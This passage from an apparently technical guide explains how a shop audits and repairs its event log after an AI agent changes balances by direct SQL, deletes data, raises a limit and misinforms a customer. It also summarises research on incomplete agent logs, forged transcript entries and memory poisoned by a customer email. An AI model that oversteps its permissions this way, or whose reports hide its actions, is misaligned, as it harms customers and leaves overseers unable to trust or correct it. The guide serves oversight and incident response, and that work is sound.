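The card refund appears in neither the shop's log nor its cloud account. The payment company has a record of it, so the shop has to download that company's list of refunds and compare it with its own events, which accountants call reconciliation. The shop should match individual refunds rather than totals, because an unrecorded refund of 120 and a recorded refund of 120 that never went out would leave the totals equal.

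| Payment company's list | Shop's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 60, key complaint-798/refund | "Refund issued 60", same key | Match |
| Refund of 120 to the customer of A-17, no key | No event | Unrecorded refund |
| Refund of 80, key complaint-801/refund | "Refund issued 30", same key | Wrong amount |
| No refund | "Refund requested 45", key complaint-805/refund | Open request |

The payment company may not have processed an open refund request yet, so the shop waits a few days before treating it as an error. The program that downloads the list should be separate from the agent and have its own read-only key, so that the shop doesn't rely on the agent for evidence about its actions.

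The unrecorded refund can lead the shop to repay the customer twice. If an employee sees no refund in the log and records the return as credit, the balance on A-17 rises from 350 to 470, and every event is valid. The customer then has 120 on the card and 120 in credit for the same goods. The payment company's list shows only one refund and the log shows only one return, so the shop has to compare both with the original purchase to find the double payment.

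The same method works for emails, bookings and bank transfers. In another part of the example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. The log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email passes through, recorded four. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the records don't show which. This is another reason to give the agent its own login.

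Zhao and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that an agent's own records cannot establish that every action followed a policy. The agent could have taken one more action and left it out, and the records would look the same. A single refund without an event shows that the log is incomplete, but to show that it is complete, the shop needs a record that every refund must reach, and one for each outside service the agent can use.

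### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

After finding the unrecorded refund, an employee may ask the agent what it did or read the log of its session. Both can give useful leads, but they come from the system under investigation.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much such records miss. Agents worked on tasks in test environments, including a file system and a web browser, and in some runs caused harm, such as copying out private files. The same language model judged each run twice, once by reading the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message, and once only by inspecting the files and data the agent left behind.

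| Who found the harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| Only the inspection of the results | 33 |
| Only the reading of the record | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

Reading the record found 76 of 127 cases (60%), and inspecting the results found 99 (78%). Inspection also raised more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the record. In most of the 10 cases that only the record revealed, the agent had followed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. The shop should therefore keep the agent's log but not rely on it alone.

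The wording of a record can also mislead its reader. Setia and colleagues kept the agent's command the same and changed the text around it. When the instructions described the work as authorised, the model that read the record recognised the harm in 1 of 6 runs, down from 4 of 6. The inspection found the harm in all 6 runs with both wordings. Six runs per wording are too few to establish the effect, but a customer's email claiming a manager's approval could similarly mislead someone reading the agent's log.

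Records also lose content without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a research tool for coding tasks. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Resuming a session is also risky, because all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user.

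Dai and colleagues' remedy was a ledger outside the harness that recorded all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then made 66 alterations to copies of the harnesses' logs and compared the logs with the ledger in both directions. The comparison found 64 of the 66 and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test on other logs, the language model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones noticed about half of the alterations. These tests covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. The ledger also recorded only whether a program succeeded, not its output, so the shop would still need the database's own record of which row changed.

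### State-transfer auditing

A tool-call log can show that an agent wrote 400 into A-17's row, but often not why. Suppose a customer's email contains "late parcels no longer need approval for credit", and the agent saves this to its memory as a rule. A week later, a new session reads the rule and credits 50 to A-17 by SQL. That session's log contains the SQL statement but doesn't show that the rule came from a customer.

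*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every transfer of information within an agent system. It distinguishes eight kinds of transfer, including actions, reading a document, summarizing a long conversation, saving to memory, handing work to a sub-agent, and rolling back after an error. At each transfer, the harness writes a record with the sources and hashes of the inputs and outputs, and any approval that applied. The records form a hash chain. For A-17, an engineer could follow them back from the SQL statement to the memory entry and then to the customer's email.

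Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 runs. Half were normal, and the other half contained one of six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs of each:

- a document with hidden instructions and a false source
- a summary that left out a rule from the user
- a memory entry that lost the limits on its use
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
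- a sub-agent that exceeded its rights

| What the harness records | Faulty runs found, of 120 | False alarms, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 (16.7%) | 0 |
| Steps in OpenTelemetry's format | 28 (23.3%) | 42 (35%) |
| All transfers, checked by fixed rules | 110 (91.7%) | 0 |
| All transfers, with a model for some checks | 118 (98.3%) | 0 |

The full records also showed the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for the tool-call log. Excluding the checks that need a model, each record typically took only 13 to 82 microseconds and about 500 bytes.

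The test favours the new method, because Shah and Kathrotia both chose the faults and designed the records, which have fields for each kind of fault. A log of tool calls contains nothing about summaries or memory, so it could hardly have found a fault there. Zero false alarms in 120 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. All the runs were controlled simulations, and Shah and Kathrotia say live agents in production still need testing.

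They also assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, but Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified harness can leave out tool calls. An outside ledger would help check that assumption, but actions that bypass the harness would remain a gap. If the agent writes a script that changes A-17's balance at three in the morning, the transfer records may show the agent creating the file but not the database write, because the server's scheduler runs the script after the session has ended. The engineer would have to find that write through the database's login alarm or the nightly comparison, and could then use the transfer records to find out why the agent wrote the script.

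## Putting the log right after an unrecorded change

For A-17, the log gives 350 and the balance table contains 400. The quickest repair is to rebuild the table, but the 400 may be the only trace of what the agent did, and a rebuild deletes it. The work should therefore go in this order:

1. Suspend the agent's write access.
2. Copy the differing rows and the records around them.
3. Find out when the change happened, who made it and who relied on it.
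4. Have the owner of the data decide what to do with the change.
5. Rebuild the table.

Security teams work in a similar order. Portland State University's course notes, *Incident Response*, name "destroying evidence to stop the bleeding" as the most common mistake and recommend isolating a machine and saving its memory before cleaning it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, advises teams to balance quick recovery against a thorough investigation. With a balance table, saving the evidence first delays recovery very little, since copying a few rows takes seconds.

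### Suspending and copying

The agent comes first because a running session could change the row again, perhaps to correct its own mistake. In PostgreSQL this takes two statements:

```
ALTER ROLE agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'agent';
```

The first blocks new connections and the second ends the open ones. The engineer does the same for any other login the agent could have used. For now, the command service should also refuse the agent's commands for A-17. Otherwise the agent might pay the promised 50 properly while the shop is still deciding what to do about the improper one.

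The copy needs one column that `SELECT *` leaves out:

```
CREATE TABLE evidence_rows AS
SELECT now() AS copied_at, b.xmin::text AS writer_tx, b.*
FROM balances AS b
WHERE account IN ('A-17', 'A-52');
```

According to PostgreSQL's *System Columns*, `xmin` contains the ID of the transaction that wrote the current version of a row. The copy stores this ID under another name because PostgreSQL reserves the name `xmin`. Somebody deleted A-88's live row, so the engineer saves its row from the shadow table instead.

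The engineer also saves the agent's transcripts and memory, the server's own log, and the database's internal journal to storage that the agent can't reach. PostgreSQL reuses the journal's files after a while unless an administrator has set it to archive them.

### Dating the write

If the login alarm or the change stream caught the write, the time is already known. Otherwise, the engineer starts with `xmin`, which a query can turn into a date if PostgreSQL has been set to store the time of every transaction. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL company, advises leaving this setting off unless something needs it, and notes that switching it on does not provide times for earlier transactions. A team that gives agents access to its database therefore has a good reason to switch it on beforehand.

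If the setting was off, the archived journal can supply the dates. Williams (2016), in *WAL-based Estimates For When a Record Was Changed*, extracted the commit times of 1,746 transactions from a test database's journal and matched them to the rows by `xmin`. The method only works for changes that the archive covers. Transaction numbers are also eventually reused, so a match on a very old row can be false.

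No program has written to row A-52 since the agent created it, so its `xmin` leads to the agent's transaction. For A-17, `xmin` leads to the projector's transaction, because the projector wrote a new version of the row when the customer bought 30, and `xmin` belongs to that version. If the purchase was on 14 November, the engineer learns only that the agent wrote to the row before then.

Backups can narrow down when the unrecorded change happened. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how to restore a backup and replay the journal up to any chosen moment. By default, recovery pauses there so that an administrator can run queries, as Crunchy Data's *Recovery Target Settings* describes. At each stop, the engineer checks whether A-17's balance agrees with the log at the row's own position. Once the agent has written 430, the two disagree at every later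 stop, because the subtracting projector carries the error of 50 forward. Each stop can therefore halve the remaining period. The purchase of 120 was on 3 November, which leaves 11 days, or 15,840 minutes, to search, so 14 stops are enough to find the right minute.

This is slow on a large database. Recovery can continue from one stopping point to a later one, but going to an earlier one means restoring the backup again. PostgreSQL also can't restore a single table this way. The restored copy is only for reading, because putting it into service would lose every purchase since the chosen moment.

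Suppose the 430 first appears at 14:06 on 12 November. For changes outside the database, the cloud company's audit log gives the time directly, if the entry still exists. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, Amazon's default log goes back 90 days, and each search covers one account and one region. If the agent deleted a volume in July and somebody notices in December, the entry survives only if the shop had already set up a permanent copy.

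### From a login to a person

The server's log shows which login was connected at 14:06, if the shop records connections, and the agent framework's log shows a session that was working on complaint 812. This identifies the session but not the person behind it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), based on a forensic examination of the agent OpenClaw, recommends tracing each action backwards through the session's transcript and putting it into one of four classes:

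- The user directly instructed it.
- The agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- The agent started it on its own.
- The evidence does not settle the question.

The write on A-17 belongs in the second class if an employee asked the agent to resolve the complaint without mentioning the table. In that case, the shop has little reason to question the employee and more reason to examine the agent's tools. According to the paper, models also do not always decide the same way, so even a complete record of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation. The shop should log only what the evidence shows, not the agent's presumed motive.

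The transcript may not name the employee. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating multi-agent systems, notes that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authorization back to the person who gave it. So the shop itself has to store the employee's name with each session.

Every other row that the same session changed needs the same treatment, and the engineer should select those rows by login and session instead of by date. In Dudycz's hotel example, a repair script selected 1,240 bookings by the date of their last change, but only about 900 had the fault. The script also recalculated room prices from a newer price list, so it could make a correct booking wrong. A search for events by the software version that wrote them would have found exactly the faulty bookings.

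### Decisions made on the wrong balance

From 12 November until the rebuild, any program or person reading the table could have acted on 430 or 400. Young recommends a temporary projection for finding what needs fixing, because it is easy to delete afterwards and the team can use it to simulate a correction before running it. For the shop, this projection replays the log and puts every balance mentioned in an event next to the one computed at that position. For A-17 it returns one line:

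| Position | Event | Balance in the event | Balance from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Statement issued | 400 | 350 |

Run over all accounts, it also finds statements that relied on false rows nobody has noticed yet.

Some decisions, such as the refused purchase of 400, leave no event in the log. The command service's own records contain that refusal and explain why the customer complained. The mail gateway has the emails that quoted a balance. There may be no record of a phone call in which an employee read 430 from the screen, so the shop should ask the staff who handled the account.

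### Discard, adopt or hold

| Decision | When it is right | Result for A-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the change | Nothing real lies behind it, as with a test value or a misread email | A rebuild gives 350 |
| Adopt the change | The shop owes the money or the thing really happened, and a person with authority confirms it | A grant of 50 and a rebuild give 400 |
| Hold the change | The evidence is missing or disputed | 350 applies until the owner decides |

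The owner of the data decides whether to adopt or discard the change, and for customer credit that is the manager, Ruiz. The agent's lack of permission doesn't settle the question, since an agent can record a real debt in the wrong place. An engineer can establish that the agent wrote 430 but not whether the shop should pay. On A-17, there is an email containing the promise, so discarding the change would leave the customer without money they were owed. The promise exceeds the limit of 25, so adopting the change needs Ruiz's approval.

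Holding a case makes sense when, for example, the customer mentions a promise that nobody can find. The engineer keeps the copied row and rebuilds the table, and the customer's page shows 350 with a note that 50 is under review. The handler computes from the log, so it already blocks the customer from spending the disputed 50. A held case needs a deadline and a way for the customer to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that an objection start from an identifier for the action, so that a customer can dispute a record without access to the company's agent software. A reference number in the note would serve as that identifier.

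If the change altered thousands of rows, the manager can approve a rule for the clear cases, such as every row with a matching written promise, and hold the rest.

### The adoption event

An employee adopts the change with a command, which goes through the same checks as any other credit correction. The handler appends this event:

```
{
  "position": 5,
  "type": "credit correction granted",
  "account": "A-17",
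  "amount": 50,
  "reason": "late_parcel",
  "evidence": "email-2291",
  "actor": "employee/lind",
  "approved_by": "manager/ruiz",
  "idempotency_key": "complaint-812/credit-correction",
  "observed": {
    "change": "balance row set from 380 to 430 by SQL",
    "made_at": "2026-11-12T14:06Z",
    "session": "agent/complaints, complaint 812",
    "seen_in": "statement at position 4"
  }
}
```

The event uses an existing type, so every projector can already process it. The "observed" part records what happened to the table and when, and `approved_by` records who confirmed the debt. The event takes the next free position and is not backdated, so a report for 30 November will still show 350, the log's balance on that day. The link to position 4 explains why the customer's statement showed 400.

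The idempotency key is the one the agent's own command would have used, so the agent can't pay the same complaint again once it has its access back.

The event alone does not repair the table. The row already contains the agent's 50, and the subtracting projector adds the event's 50 on top:

| What the shop does | Log gives | Table contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 350 | 400 |
| Rebuilds only (discard) | 350 | 350 |
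| Rebuilds, then appends the grant | 400 | 400 |
| Appends the grant, then rebuilds | 400 | 450, then 400 |
| Appends the grant and never rebuilds | 400 | 450 |

Rebuilding before the append is better because the customer never sees 450. The mistake in the last row of the table is easy to make, since the engineer expects an event to correct everything computed from it. The next comparison then shows a difference of 50 on A-17 again, and a hurried employee might adopt that too. The repeated key and the already cited email would stop a second payment.

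The same error can occur in other systems. The accounting software subscribes to events and never received the 430, so the grant correctly raises its balance from 350 to 400. But a reporting database that copies the balance table every night contains 400, and if it also adds up events, the grant raises its balance to 450. The engineer has to list the programs that copied the row and reset them too.

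Correcting one account rarely justifies replaying the whole log. Cratis can replay a single partition (one part of the data). Its documentation warns that a successful replay request doesn't mean the replay has finished, and recommends reading some values back afterwards. A full rebuild needs rehearsal because, according to arc42, a team's first attempt during an incident can take days.

### False events in the log

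A false event that the agent inserted needs different treatment, because the projector has processed it like any other, so the log and the table contain the same error. Suppose the agent inserted "credit granted 50" with SQL, both show 400, and Ruiz is willing to allow 25. A single event of −25 would bring both to 375. Young explains that accountants prefer a full reversal, because a later reader can see what the shop intended without working it out. Here that means an event of −50 that refers to the false event, then a grant of 25. Kleanthous, in *Event immutability and dealing with change*, warns against appending the correct event without reversing the wrong one, which would bring A-17 to 425.

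An edited event is harder to correct. If the agent changed the purchase of 120 to 70, replaying the log gives 400, but the table still contains the correct 350. A correcting event of −50 would bring the log to 350, but the projector would also subtract 50 from the table, leaving it at 300.

Dudycz advises against editing stored events, even wrong ones, because the mistake is part of the history. But the agent's edit has removed part of the history, so two employees can use the emergency login to restore the original event from a backup, check it against the saved hash, and append an event that describes the repair. The table needs no change. If the original is lost, they append the −50 and rebuild.

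The event at position 4 correctly records that the customer received a statement for 400, although that amount was wrong. If the shop discards the agent's change, it sends a new statement and appends "statement corrected, 350" with a reference to position 4. The year-end report needs to process that event type, or it will keep using 400.

### Changes that the log cannot settle

For a deleted volume or a sent email, no replay can help. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent changed:

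- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The person or program doing the repair can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

They point out that an audit log may meet only the first. Many cloud logs don't meet even that, because they record that somebody deleted a volume but not what was on it.

| Change | What outside records can supply | What the shop appends |
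|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the volume with the receipts | Time and token from the cloud log, older files from backups, some newer ones from the payment company and customers | "Receipts lost", with the period and what the shop recovered |
| The agent raised the goodwill limit for an hour | The approved value from the settings history, and the time from the database journal | "Unauthorised limit change observed" |
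| The agent emailed the customer that the balance was 430 | Text, recipient and time from the mail gateway | "Customer misinformed", then "correction sent" |

Before Railway recovered its database, PocketOS rebuilt bookings from the same kind of sources, but some of the missing data had no other copy. An event that records a loss is more useful than a reconstructed receipt that looks original.

Restoring from a backup can erase later changes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a second writer changed a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy removed both writers' changes. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The shop should therefore restore the volume under another name and copy back only the missing files.

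The engineer sets the goodwill limit back to 25 and leaves the hour when it was higher out of the dated history of approved rules. If the raise were recorded there as a normal "goodwill limit changed" event, a recheck of old events would accept every credit granted under the higher limit. Each of those credits needs its own decision to discard, adopt or hold it. Settings stored in files need separate backups because PostgreSQL's journal doesn't restore changes to its configuration files, including the one that controls who may connect.

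An email fails the third condition, so the shop can only send another one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo by its consequences, and notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release. If the agent has told the customer that the 50 is theirs, that is a reason to adopt the change even if the original promise was doubtful.

A false statement is hardest to correct when it is in somebody else's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic could correct its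 own records at any time, but not those of the police. If the shop's agent reported A-17's customer to a credit agency for a debt that did not exist, the shop should tell the agency the same day, include the report's number, and log the agency's confirmation.

### Removing the cause

The investigation shows which change would have prevented the write. If the agent used an old password, the engineer removes it and adds the login to the tests that attempt forbidden writes. If the agent had no command for the task, the shop adds one. On A-17, the agent now has the credit correction command and a way to ask for approval.

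Young suggests asking of every event type what happens if somebody makes a mistake. One of his examples is a system with an event for a truck leaving but none for a guard who scanned the wrong truck. Until now, the shop had no event for mistakes in "statement issued" either. Dudycz would ask the staff how they fix such errors today and turn the answer into a command with permissions and a mandatory reason, because otherwise "someone will do it with an UPDATE at 23:00". Bulk repairs then use the same command.

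Sometimes the cause is in a handler. May describes a projection that crashed because a task referred to an observation that did not exist. The developers confirmed with the business that this should never happen and made the handler reject such tasks. The shop's statement handler needs a similar change so that it computes the balance itself from the events.

The agent gets its login back once the forbidden writes fail again and a new comparison finds no difference on the repaired accounts. Its memory or instructions also need a note that complaint 812 is settled, because its old session may have saved A-17's balance as 430.
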